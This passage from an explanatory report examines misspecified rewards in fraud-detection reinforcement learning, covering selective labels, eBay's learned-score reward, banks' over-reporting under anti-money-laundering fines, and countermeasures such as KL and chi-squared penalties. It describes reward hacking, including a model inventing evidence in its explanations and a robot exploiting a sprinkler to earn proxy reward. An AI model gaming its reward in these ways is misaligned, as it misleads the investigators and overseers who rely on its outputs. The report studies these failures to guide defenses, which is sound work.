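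The failure still matters to a bank, because investigators use the model's reasons to decide what to do about a flag. It shows that the reward left out something the designers wanted, but not that inventing evidence earned the model more reward. If the company began rewarding explanations that investigators approved of, convincing inventions could earn reward directly. The researchers propose adding a reward for factual accuracy, with an automatic checker to penalise invented details.

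### No documented collapse into flagging everything

A search of research papers found no deployed reinforcement learning system that had collapsed into flagging every transaction. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies seldom publish such failures. A company that sets its cut-offs after training, as eBay did in its tests, might not notice such a collapse. All the published reward functions also give a false alarm a lower reward than a correct pass, though only slightly lower in eBay's few-shot example.

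The nearest case is a laboratory experiment in which Dang and Tran trained an agent on the European card data with Lin's reward and tested it on 30% of the transactions. It classified only 34.8% of these correctly. It flagged about 65% of the genuine payments but caught 37 of roughly 148 frauds. Flagging the same number of payments at random would have caught more than twice as many frauds.

This was a failure to learn, not reward hacking. Dang and Tran do not report their value of $\lambda$, but for any value, either flagging everything or passing everything would have earned more reward than their agent did. Mixed-up labels may have contributed, because the article uses 1 for fraud when describing the data but 0 for the rare class when describing the agent's actions. With its decisions reversed, the agent would have caught about 75% of the fraud and flagged about 35% of the genuine payments.

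In a simulated task from *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), the agent decides for each card payment whether to ask the customer for a second proof of identity. The simulation assumes that criminals cannot provide the proof, so asking every time catches more fraud, which gives the agent an incentive to over-flag. But frequent requests wear out honest customers' patience, and the card company loses its commission when a customer gives up on a payment.

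## Blocked transactions and learned scores in place of outcomes

All the published fraud rewards penalize false alarms, but the penalty applies only if someone finds out that the alarm was false. When a bank approves a fraudulent card payment, the cardholder usually disputes it, which leads to a chargeback, a reversal that marks the payment as fraud in the bank's records. When the bank blocks a payment, no money moves, so no one disputes it, and the bank records only the block, whether or not the payment was fraudulent.

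Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because a system's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named it in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases him. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite gap in tax records. Audits confirm fraud among the firms that inspectors chose, but no one knows which of the unaudited firms committed fraud.

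### What old records can test

Suppose a developer trains a new policy on a bank's past payments, with a reward that penalizes false alarms. If the policy blocks a payment that the bank approved, the records show whether the payment was fraudulent, so the reward can penalize a false alarm. If the bank also blocked the payment, there is no recorded outcome to base a penalty on. Once the new policy is in use, the payments it blocks will have no outcomes either, so its own false alarms can't be identified in the next set of records.

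D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same split in his work for a small-loans company. He could easily test a new system on loans that it would have refused but the loan officers had approved, because the company knew whether those borrowers had repaid. When the system would have approved someone the officers had refused, there was no repayment record because no loan had been made.

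The resulting uncertainty can be large. Suppose a new fraud policy would release 200 payments that the bank blocked, and a missed fraud costs 100 and a false alarm 5, as before. If all 200 payments are genuine, the new policy saves the bank 1,000. If all are fraudulent, it costs the bank 20,000. The records are consistent with either case and any mix of the two. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. Without some assumption about the outcomes nobody has seen yet, the same records are consistent with error rates of both 0% and 100% among the decisions a system automates.

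A common statistical correction gives extra weight to approved cases that resemble the refused ones. It requires every kind of case to have some chance of approval, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely true. If a bank always blocks a certain kind of payment, it has no approved examples to weight.

Leaving blocked cases out of the training data can make a model worse. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about the payment company Stripe, Manapat describes how engineers trained a new fraud model after the old one had been blocking payments for a year. They used the same method and amount of data, but the new model did much worse. Manapat doubts that criminals had changed their behaviour enough to explain such a large drop. The old model had blocked much of the fraud that was easiest to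 recognise, so the new one had few confirmed examples of it to learn from.

Tests on approved cases can also greatly underestimate a model's errors. In a lending simulation, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) estimated from past approvals that about 1.4% of the borrowers a model accepted would default. In a representative sample of new applicants, about 21% of those the model accepted defaulted.

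### Counting every blocked case as fraud

Another option is to record every block as a fraud and train the next model on the result. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common practice and simulates its effects using more than 500,000 online applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent.

The researchers trained a model on three months of applications. On the fourth month they chose a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine applicants, and on the fifth they measured how many genuine applicants it actually flagged. They ran four rounds, each using data from one month later than the last. After the first round, both for training and for choosing the cut-off, they labelled as fraud every application that earlier models had flagged, plus the frauds those models had missed.

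In every round, the false-alarm rate appeared to be 5% when the researchers chose the cut-off. Measured with the real labels, the rate for the group marked "Old" rose from 8% to 30%.

Labels deteriorate quickly when flagged applicants are recorded as frauds. Among 100,000 applications with 1,000 frauds, a model with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 4,950 honest applicants. If it also catches half the fraud and the other half is discovered later, the next training set contains 5,950 "frauds", 83% of whom are honest people. The next model learns to flag applicants like them. Its cut-off doesn't correct this, because honest people already marked as frauds no longer count towards the 5% limit. If each model flags everyone who resembles an earlier false alarm, plus 5% of the remaining honest applicants, the true false-alarm rate rises from 5% in the first round to 9.8%, 14.3% and 18.5% in the next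 three.

Pombal and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to set a separate cut-off for each age group to equalise their false-alarm rates, but the gap between the groups still tended to widen. The other was to drop the oldest training data, which seemed to bring the apparent and real rates closer together but widened the gap.

In reinforcement learning, counting every blocked transaction as caught fraud would cancel any penalty for false alarms. Suppose a caught fraud earns one point, a false alarm loses ten, and passing a payment earns nothing. With every block counted as caught fraud, blocking always earns a point, even when the payment is certainly genuine. This is worse than rewarding detection alone, which gives zero for blocking such a payment.

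Kozodoi and colleagues measured the damage in lending. Their lender had, unusually, approved some loans at random, so they could test models on applicants of every kind. A model trained only on approved applicants ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 80% of the time. This fell to 67% when the researchers added the refused applicants to the training data and labelled them all as defaulters. Their own method, which inferred labels for only some of the refused applicants, reached 82%. Inferred outcomes can therefore help, but the 2-point gain was much smaller than the 13-point loss from labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter.

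### eBay's reward for purchases without outcomes

eBay replaced the missing outcomes with a learned risk score. Its 2025 system had learned only from purchases with known outcomes. In 2026, Qu and colleagues published a version that trained on about 2.06 million approved purchases and 3.91 million that eBay's older system had blocked, all from February 2026. Blocked purchases make up about two-thirds of this training data, which may not be their share of eBay's traffic.

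A language model again wrote the reward functions, ten in each of 40 rounds. The function the researchers kept has two parts, or streams. For approved purchases, blocking a fraud earns 2 points, blocking a genuine purchase loses 3, passing a fraud loses 2, and passing a genuine purchase earns nothing. The code multiplies these points by a weight based on the purchase's dollar value.

Nobody knows the outcomes of purchases that the old system blocked, so their reward depends on a score between 0 and 1 from one of eBay's newest fraud models. Blocking earns points if the score is above a threshold, and passing earns points if it is below. A choice that goes strongly against the score loses points. The score therefore acts as a reward model for these purchases.

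The prompt gave the language model 14 pieces of evidence about each blocked purchase, including scores from two older generations of fraud models. According to the prompt, a high old score and a low new one might indicate a mistaken block. The final code converts two of the old scores to the new scale but never uses them. The reward depends only on one new score and a threshold set by the buyer's type.

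Qu and colleagues chose between reward functions by the precision of the resulting policies on purchases from March 2026. Precision can be calculated only from purchases with known outcomes, so the choice depended only on decisions about those purchases. It did not test whether the reward functions scored blocked purchases correctly.

### The bonus for blocking early

eBay wants to stop fraud before the card issuer's check, and the code adds a flat bonus of 0.5 for blocking at that first stage. For buyer segment 0, established and regularly active customers, the threshold is 0.70. With $s$ for the score, the first-stage rewards are

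$$\text{block: }\ 1.8\,\big[\max(s-0.7,\,0)-2\max(0.5-s,\,0)\big]+0.5$$

$$\text{pass: }\ 1.8\,\big[\max(0.7-s,\,0)-2\max(s-0.75,\,0)\big]$$

Without the bonus, blocking earns more than passing only when the score is above 0.70. The table shows the rewards with the bonus. The last column adds the higher of the two second-stage rewards, assuming the score stays the same.

| Score | Block at first stage | Pass at first stage | Pass, plus second stage |
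|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.18 | −0.08 |

If only the first stage counts, blocking and passing earn the same reward when $3.6s-1.3=1.26-1.8s$, at a score of about 0.47. If passing also earns the second-stage reward, they are equal when $0.5=2.8\,(0.7-s)$, at about 0.52. The second figure is probably closer to what the policy learned from, because Qu and colleagues add up the rewards from both stages. They report neither figure and describe the threshold for low-risk buyers as 0.70.

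A break-even score of about 0.5 is not unreasonable in itself. When each stage is a separate decision, the rewards of 2, −3 and −2 for approved purchases imply a flagging threshold of $3/7$, or about 43%. If the score is an accurate probability of fraud, the bonus brings the two streams closer together for established buyers.

But the bonus lowers the break-even score by the same amount for every type of buyer, and some types started with a lower one. For customers returning after a long absence, the score falls from 0.50 to about 0.27, or 0.32 with the second stage. The prompt had warned that the old system blocked too many of these customers, and it had asked for caution.

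Qu and colleagues present the code as easy to audit, and anyone can check this calculation. But a reader who looked only at the thresholds would misjudge when blocking increases the reward, because the bonus also rewards blocking itself, whether or not the purchase is fraudulent.

### What the clamp does to dollar amounts

The last line of the code limits every reward to between −2 and 2. This limit applies after the reward is multiplied by the dollar weight, so it can remove most of the weighting.

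At the first stage, the code also multiplies the rewards for approved purchases by 1.05. A false alarm therefore reaches the limit at a weight of about 0.63, and a caught or missed fraud at about 0.95. The paper defines the weight as the dollar amount multiplied by a sampling weight, but does not specify whether the researchers then rescaled it. If weights are roughly in dollars, blocking a \$10 fraud earns the same 2 points as blocking a \$1,000 fraud.

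The limit would also reduce the penalty for a false alarm from 3 to 2, the same as the penalty for a missed fraud, which would lower the flagging threshold for a single decision from 43% to 33%. One of the 2025 reward functions, as Qu and colleagues printed it, treats weights below 50 as low, which suggests that weights were in dollars then. This evidence is weak because a language model also wrote that line.

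Much smaller weights would preserve the difference between cheap and expensive purchases, but at a weight of 0.1, catching a confirmed fraud early would earn only 0.21 points. That is less than half the bonus for blocking an established buyer's purchase whose outcome is unknown. The rewards for blocked purchases have no dollar weighting, although the prompt specified it for both streams.

### A policy that sees the score that rewards it

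The policy's main inputs are eBay's newest risk scores. According to the paper's notes on the reward function, these include the score that sets the reward for blocked purchases. On those purchases, the policy can earn a high reward by copying a rule about that score, without learning anything new about fraud.

Suppose the fraud model scores purchases by a group of established buyers at 0.8, but only 10% of them are fraudulent. Blocking a purchase at the first stage gives a reward of 0.68 and passing it gives -0.18, so training pushes the policy towards blocking them all. The rewards for approved purchases would favour passing, because 10% is well below the 43% threshold. But if the old system blocked every purchase in the group, there are no outcomes to correct the score.

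The policy also applies what it learns this way to new purchases. The inputs that Qu and colleagues describe do not show whether the old system approved a purchase, so the policy must treat purchases with the same scores alike. Approved purchases are probably scarce at high scores, since the old system blocked much of what looked risky. The learned score would then have the most influence in that range, because fewer real outcomes are available there to contradict it.

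A language model trained against a reward model can produce new kinds of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. A fraud policy trained on a learned score cannot change the purchases it receives, so it can only adopt the score's errors on them. Those errors may still be large, because fraud models usually learn from approved purchases and must extrapolate to blocked ones. The errors need not all lead to over-flagging. In the lending simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a model trained only on approved applicants underestimated the risk of new applicants.

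Qu and colleagues acknowledge the main risk, which is that the reward can pass on the old system's bias if that system blocked purchases because of information that the newest models lack. They caution against treating these rewards as true labels.

### Results on later purchases

The researchers tested the policy on purchases from April to July 2026, which they had kept out of training and selection. The table compares the policy's precision by dollar value with that of eBay's older production score and a policy trained with the 2025 method, which used only approved purchases.

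| Recall, by value | Production score | Approved purchases only | Approved and blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| 85% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

The new policy did best at every level over the four months combined, but not in every month. The next table shows its lead, in percentage points, over the policy trained only on approved purchases.

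| Recall, by value | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +2.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +4.8 |
| 85% | +2.8 | −5.3 | −1.2 | +5.0 |
| 90% | −2.1 | −1.4 | −7.2 | +3.8 |

The new policy lost to the older method in five of the twelve comparisons, including three of the four months at 90% recall. Qu and colleagues attribute the losses at 90% to timing. Over the whole period at that level, the older method stopped 12.5% of its blocked fraud before the issuer's check, compared with 64.8% for the new policy. Waiting until after the check improved the older method's precision, but eBay sent more fraud to card issuers as a result. Against the production score, the new policy lost only once, by 0.6 points at 80% recall in July.

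The overall gain also looks less impressive month by month. At 80% recall, the new policy beat the production score by 8.1 points over the four months together, but by no more than 3.5 points in any single month. This is probably largely because the overall comparison applies the same cut-offs to all four months, while the monthly comparisons set them separately for each month. Part of the overall gain may therefore come from scores that are more consistent over time, rather than from better separation of fraud and genuine purchases within a month. Such consistency is useful to a company that has to set its cut-offs in advance.

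The paper does not say outright that it left blocked purchases out of the test, but it must have, because precision and recall require known outcomes. Recall here means the share of fraud caught by the new policy among the frauds that eBay's old system let through. As in D'Amour's lending example, the test can show whether extra blocks would have been correct, but not whether the policy would release honest customers whom the old system blocked, or how many frauds it would release with them. *SR-Fraud* (September 2026), which describes a payment-fraud system, has the same limitation because it reports results only for 16,140 payments that earlier checks had allowed.

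The missing purchases also make the comparison with the production score less fair. That score comes from the older models that helped decide what to block, so much of the fraud it rated as riskiest is probably absent from the test. The new policy also had the advantage of newer scores. The comparison between the two trained policies is fairer because both used the newest scores and were evaluated on the same test. Their overall difference is reasonable evidence that the blocked purchases contained useful information for judging approved ones, although the paper gives no margin of error.

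Some of the test labels may also change. Qu and colleagues used chargebacks recorded by 1 September 2026, but cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a payment, according to the payment company Adyen. Purchases from early May onwards could therefore still have turned out to be fraudulent after that date. Cardholders had had only one to two months to dispute purchases from July, when the new policy had its largest leads over the older method.

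Waiting longer would complete the labels for approved purchases but not for blocked ones. eBay could learn about those by approving a small random sample of the purchases it would normally block, but Qu and colleagues report no such sample.

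## Banks that over-report suspicious transactions

Money-laundering law puts a bank in the position of the trained systems in the earlier examples, which responded to a reward that a bank had set. The bank must report transactions that look like attempts to disguise criminal money, and the authorities can fine it for failing to report one that turns out to be laundering. If it reports an honest customer, it loses only the staff time spent on the report.

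### What the fine does to the reporting threshold

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this arrangement with one bank, one government and one money transfer, which is laundering with probability $\alpha$. The bank can pay $m$ to monitor the transfer. It then sees a high or low signal, which is right with probability $\delta$. Filing a report costs the bank a further $c$.

The government sees only whether a report arrived, not the signal itself, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows about its customer. The government then chooses how hard to investigate. Its effort $I$ is the probability that it finds out the truth, and costs $kI^2$. It fines the bank $F$ if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never fines it for a needless report.

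Suppose the bank puts the probability of laundering at $p$, and the government investigates unreported transfers with effort $I_0$. Staying silent costs the bank $p\,I_0F$ on average, and reporting costs $c$, so the bank reports when

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{c}{I_0F}$$

A bank deciding whether to report a transaction faces the same flagging threshold, with a small fixed cost for any report and a large expected cost for a miss. Doubling the fine for a miss halves the threshold.

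Suppose 10% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A high signal means a 50% chance of laundering, and a low one means 1.2%. Prosecuting a launderer is worth \$1,000 to society, and investigating with effort $I$ costs \$500 times $I^2$, so the government's best effort equals the probability of laundering. Monitoring costs the bank \$2 and a report costs \$10.

If the bank reports only high signals, the government investigates unreported transfers with effort 0.012. A fine of \$10,000 gives a reporting threshold of 8.2%, so the bank reports high signals and ignores low ones. A fine of \$100,000 lowers the threshold to 0.82%. Even a transfer with a low signal is riskier than that, and the bank reports everything. With $p_0$ for the probability of laundering after a low signal, the highest fine that avoids this is

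$$F_{\max}=\frac{c}{p_0I_0}$$

or about \$67,000 here. The table gives the results for 1,000 transfers, 100 of them laundering. The net benefit is the value of the prosecutions minus the costs of monitoring, reporting and investigating.

| Fine | The bank's choice | Reports | Launderers prosecuted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about \$420 | Does not monitor | 0 | 10 | \$5,000 |
| \$3,460 to \$67,240 | Reports high signals | 180 | 45 | \$18,800 |
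| Above \$67,240 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10 | −\$7,000 |

(Between the first two ranges, the model has no outcome in which both sides settle on a fixed choice.)

When the bank reports everything, the chance that a reported transfer is laundering falls from 50% to the base rate of 10%. The government has no reason to investigate one report harder than another, so it prosecutes as few launderers as it would with no reports. The very high fine is worse than no fine, because the bank still pays to monitor and to write 1,000 useless reports. The drop is sudden because there are only two signals. With finer evidence, the bank would gradually start reporting less suspicious transfers as the fine rose.

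### A fee for each report

A suitable fine does not always exist. It has to be high enough to make the bank monitor and low enough to stop it reporting everything, and Takáts shows that both are possible only if

$$m\ \le\ \frac{(1-\alpha)(2\delta-1)}{1-\delta}\,c$$

In the example, the condition holds only if monitoring costs at most 7.2 times as much as a report. It would fail if automation cut the cost of a report from \$10 to 10 cents. The bank would then monitor only if the fine were at least \$1,840, but any fine above \$670 would make it report everything.

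Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which raises $c$. Each report dilutes the value of all the others, and a bank ignores that effect unless it is charged for it. With the 10-cent report, a fee of 18 cents would be enough for some fine to work. With the \$10 report and a fine of \$100,000, any fee from \$5 to just under \$590 would stop the bank from reporting low signals without discouraging it from monitoring or reporting high ones. The government would not need to know the right fee precisely, and it could return the money to the industry without weakening the incentive, as long as a bank's refund did not depend on how much it reported.

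He also proposes lower fines and a period free of fines for banks that report well. He argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. If the value of a prosecution rose by 50%, the government would investigate unreported transfers 50% more, and the highest safe fine would drop by a third. By this reasoning, the United States was wrong to raise fines after the attacks of September 2001.

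### The American evidence for the model

Takáts tested the model against US totals. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks filed about 20,000 more suspicious activity reports each year from 1997 to 2000, and about 45,000 more each year from 2001 to 2004. But prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of laundering stayed at roughly 8% of GDP. In 2005 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, warned that institutions were filing them whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

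This pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The totals cover only a few years, with no comparison group, and prosecutors may have changed their priorities for other reasons. The prosecution figures also include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out cases where a report helped to convict someone of a more serious crime.

### Two studies of Italian banks

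Comparing banks under the same law is more informative. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential records from the Bank of Italy and Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports. They compared the change in reporting at banks that the authorities had inspected in 2012 and 2013 with the change at banks that had not been inspected. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that the two groups share.

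Inspected banks filed more reports than they otherwise would have. The effect came from inspections that led to action against the bank, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Both high-risk and low-quality reports increased, and Gara and colleagues conclude that oversight increased the information banks shared without reducing its quality.

A bank that lowers its reporting threshold will usually catch more real laundering, so a rise in useful reports does not rule out crying wolf. Suppose a bank goes from 100 reports, 20 of them useful, to 200 reports, 30 of them useful. The useful share has dropped from 20% to 15%. Whether enforcement gets better or worse then depends on how many reports investigators can examine properly.

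The finding is also compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure on banks improves enforcement until the fine gets too high. Italian banks may have been below that point. Inspections also differ from a fine for missed laundering, because inspectors can criticise how a bank monitors its customers. That can improve the bank's information about which transactions are suspicious, as well as change its threshold for reporting them.

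dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reached a less favourable conclusion from Italian data for 2009 to 2012. Italy had just replaced fixed reporting criteria with a "risk-based" system that relied on banks' own judgement, partly to reduce needless reports. Their model adds people who decide whether to launder money. A person is deterred by the difference between the chance of a report if guilty and the chance if innocent. Reporting everyone deters nobody, since an honest customer then faces the same treatment as a launderer.

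The threshold that deters best differs from the one that makes the fewest errors. Suppose the evidence about a transaction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for launderers and −1 for honest customers, and the expected sanction is 1.3 in the model's units. The table compares two thresholds.

| Report if the evidence exceeds | Share of transactions that are laundering | Honest transactions reported, as a share of all | Total errors |
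|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 5% | 11% |

The stricter test makes fewer errors but allows more laundering. Deterrence can therefore require some over-reporting. Takáts's model includes the benefit of deterrence only as part of the fixed value of a prosecution.

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues conclude from regressions on the Italian data that false reports probably increased after the reform and missed laundering decreased, so deterrence improved but accuracy fell. They inferred the fall in missed laundering from their model, since nobody observes all the laundering that banks fail to report. They also assumed that the intelligence unit judged every report correctly. If it dismissed some reports of real laundering, the analysis would overstate the number of false reports.

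The two studies reach different conclusions about the quality of Italian reporting, but they address different questions. Gara and colleagues measured how an inspection changed reporting at one bank relative to others, while dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied reporting after a reform that affected every bank. If banks across the country lowered their threshold for reporting, the change would largely cancel out in the first study's comparison. That study has the stronger design for judging the effect of inspections, but neither varied the size of the fine, which is the subject of Takáts's prediction.

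### Recent American reports and rules

American institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN's civil penalties in fiscal 2025 exceeded \$1.3 billion. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year, up 8%. The different months alone can't explain so large a gap, so the two sources probably count reports differently. The ten largest filers produced about 45% of the reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

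Growth in the number of reports doesn't by itself show that banks are over-reporting, because crime and payments may have grown too. The published evidence of the reports' usefulness doesn't settle the question either. In fiscal 2025, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, opened cases in which 88.6% of the main subjects already appeared in some report under the same law, including routine reports of large cash transactions. FinCEN presents this figure as a sign of the data's value, but it is closer to recall than to precision, and it would be near 100% if banks reported every customer.

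Only about 10% of those cases began with a suspicious activity report. Five FBI programmes, covering crimes such as complex fraud and terrorism, matched their subjects to about 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4% of the total. The 0.4% figure understates the reports' usefulness, since other agencies also search them and a report may matter years later.

US regulators have tried to reduce needless filing of suspicious activity reports. Under guidance that FinCEN and four banking regulators issued on 9 October 2025, cash transactions close to the \$10,000 reporting limit do not require a suspicious activity report unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the limit. Banks also do not have to carry out a separate review of a customer after filing a report. *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*, from America's Credit Unions, explains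 that FinCEN suggested in 2000 that institutions report continuing activity every 90 days, and that over time people came to treat this suggestion as a requirement to conduct such reviews.

The guidance also confirms that banks need not document a decision not to file, as NCUA (2025), the regulator of credit unions, sets out. A Treasury official, John Hurley, had acknowledged complaints about the "increasingly onerous" records that banks had to keep of such decisions, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. This paperwork affects the threshold directly. If documenting a decision not to report costs $d$, the bank reports when

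$$p\ \ge\ \frac{c-d}{I_0F}$$

In the numerical example with a \$10,000 fine, \$9 of paperwork would lower the threshold from 8.2% to 0.82%, enough to make the bank report everything. Removing the paperwork would raise the threshold as much as a \$9 reporting fee would, and banks are much more likely to welcome that than a fee.

Under a rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April, once a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running the programme. If banks came to expect fewer penalties for isolated misses, they would raise their thresholds for reporting. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule for its banks in July, with a focus on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In August, the accounting firm BDO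 (2026) noted that FinCEN had set no date for a final version. FinCEN's proposal leaves the reporting requirements unchanged (K2 Integrity, *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*).

### Banks compared with trained policies

A law that penalizes banks for failing to report suspicious transactions, but not for reporting too many, gives them an incentive to lower their threshold and file doubtful reports. A one-sided penalty lowers a trained policy's threshold for flagging transactions in the same way.

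But every report takes a bank some work. When Takáts was writing, FinCEN estimated that each one took a compliance officer half an hour to three hours. This work keeps the bank's threshold for reporting above zero, unlike the threshold of a fraud policy rewarded only for detection. The bank's threshold falls toward zero as reporting gets easier, which is why Takáts expected new technology to make over-reporting worse.

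Bank staff also know what the reports are for, so regulators can ask for "highly useful" information without defining it exactly, and a conscientious compliance officer can hold back a report that would waste an investigator's time. Training a policy only on the reward gives it no incentive to do so. But knowing the purpose may not change much when the fine is large, because the officer who holds back a report risks a penalty while the investigators get the benefit.

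Banks can also lobby for a different rule. The 2025 guidance followed longstanding requests from the industry, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025). Lobbying differs from reward tampering, in which a fraud policy would alter its own reward, because the regulator still makes the decision. Banks that lobby can tell a regulator that its penalties are producing useless reports, but they have an interest in lower fines even when the existing ones work well.

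## Countermeasures and their measured effect

When a policy is trained on a faulty reward, its designers have to fix the problem. They can keep the policy close to one they trust, score its actions more cautiously, train a better reward model, penalise reward hacking when they detect it, or correct the reward itself.

The countermeasures can be compared on the European card data, split into the four invented risk groups. With the earlier costs of 100 for a missed fraud and 5 for a false alarm, the good detector costs the bank 10,015 and flagging every transaction costs it 1,421,575.

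### Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how much true reward $r^{\star}$ the best policy under a KL penalty gains when the training reward is a proxy $\tilde r$:

$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\left(r^{\star},\ \frac{e^{\tilde r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\tilde r/\beta}\big]}\right)$$

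The covariance is over answers from the reference policy. Training helps if the answers with the largest values of $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ tend to be good. A weaker penalty (a smaller $\beta$) gives the highest proxy scores more influence, so a few overrated answers can turn the gain into a loss.

Suppose 50% of the reference policy's answers are worth 0 and 49% are worth 2, and the proxy scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 1% are hacks, which the proxy scores at 5 but which are worth −5.

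| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Hacks after training | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5% | +0.16 |
| 2 | 6.2% | +0.12 |
| 1 | 26% | −0.96 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from a wrong reward can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$. A developer could estimate this damage before training from a sample of reference answers with true labels, but a sample of a few hundred would usually miss a hack that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

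In the fraud case, the effect of a KL penalty depends almost entirely on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is the bank's existing system, which flags one in 1,000 of the transactions outside the riskiest group. If the reward counts only detection, the best policy under the penalty flags one of these transactions more often than not when the transaction's probability of fraud is above $\beta\log 999$, or about $6.9\beta$. With $\beta=0.007$ this threshold is 4.8%, which matches the threshold implied by the bank's own costs, and the policy behaves much like the good detector. With $\beta=0.0001$ the threshold is 0.07%, and the policy costs the bank more than 110,000. If the reference policy instead flags half of all transactions at random, the threshold is zero for every $\beta$, and the penalty doesn't prevent over-flagging.

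Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on true performance as stopping earlier. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives an early-stopping method that provably avoids overoptimisation. In a simple version for the fraud case, we can plot each policy by the frauds it catches and the false alarms it raises. The reward for detection increases along the fraud axis, and the true reward increases in a direction about 3 degrees away from that axis. A training step within 87 degrees of the fraud axis therefore can't lower the true reward, which allows up to 20 false alarms for each extra fraud caught. Flagging the second-riskiest group would add 39 for each extra fraud, so training would stop at the good detector. But this method requires knowing the 3-degree angle, which comes from the costs of 100 and 5, and a bank that knew the angle could have put the right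 penalty in the reward instead.

Laidlaw's bound suggests penalising the chi-squared divergence between the new and reference policies' distributions of states and actions. If the new policy always takes an action that the reference policy takes one time in 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.9 but the chi-squared divergence is 999. The training objective uses the square root of the latter, about 32. Nobody can compute this divergence exactly in a complex task, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. They used its output to estimate the divergence and lowered the reward for behaviour that the reference policy rarely showed.

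They tested the penalties on five tasks. Three came from Pan and colleagues, though the insulin task now used cost as the proxy and the patient's health as the true reward. In the fourth, a small reward model supplied the proxy reward for training a chatbot, and a larger one supplied the true reward. In the fifth, a robot had to water tomatoes, but could also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered to it. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

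| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

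Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference. The chi-squared penalty prevented this in all five tasks, but the size of the improvement varied. In the insulin task, it closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the epidemic task it closed only 11%.

Most of the advantage outside the chatbot task came from measuring states as well as actions, rather than from replacing KL with chi-squared. A KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9 for insulin, nearly as good as chi-squared, and a KL penalty on states alone gave the best epidemic result, −10.24. In the chatbot task, where the two kinds of measurement are equivalent, chi-squared scored 0.13 higher than KL, which is less than the standard deviation of the KL runs. The results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues reported each penalty at the strength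 that gave the highest true reward, which a developer who needs a proxy can't measure.

Liu and colleagues went further and trained the policy against the worst true reward that fits an assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw's, partly because their method maximises worst-case reward, and their true rewards remained competitive. They also found that the second network in Laidlaw's method had trained too little, so the policy still reached situations that the reference policy never had, where the guarantee does not apply. Training that network for longer greatly reduced this problem.

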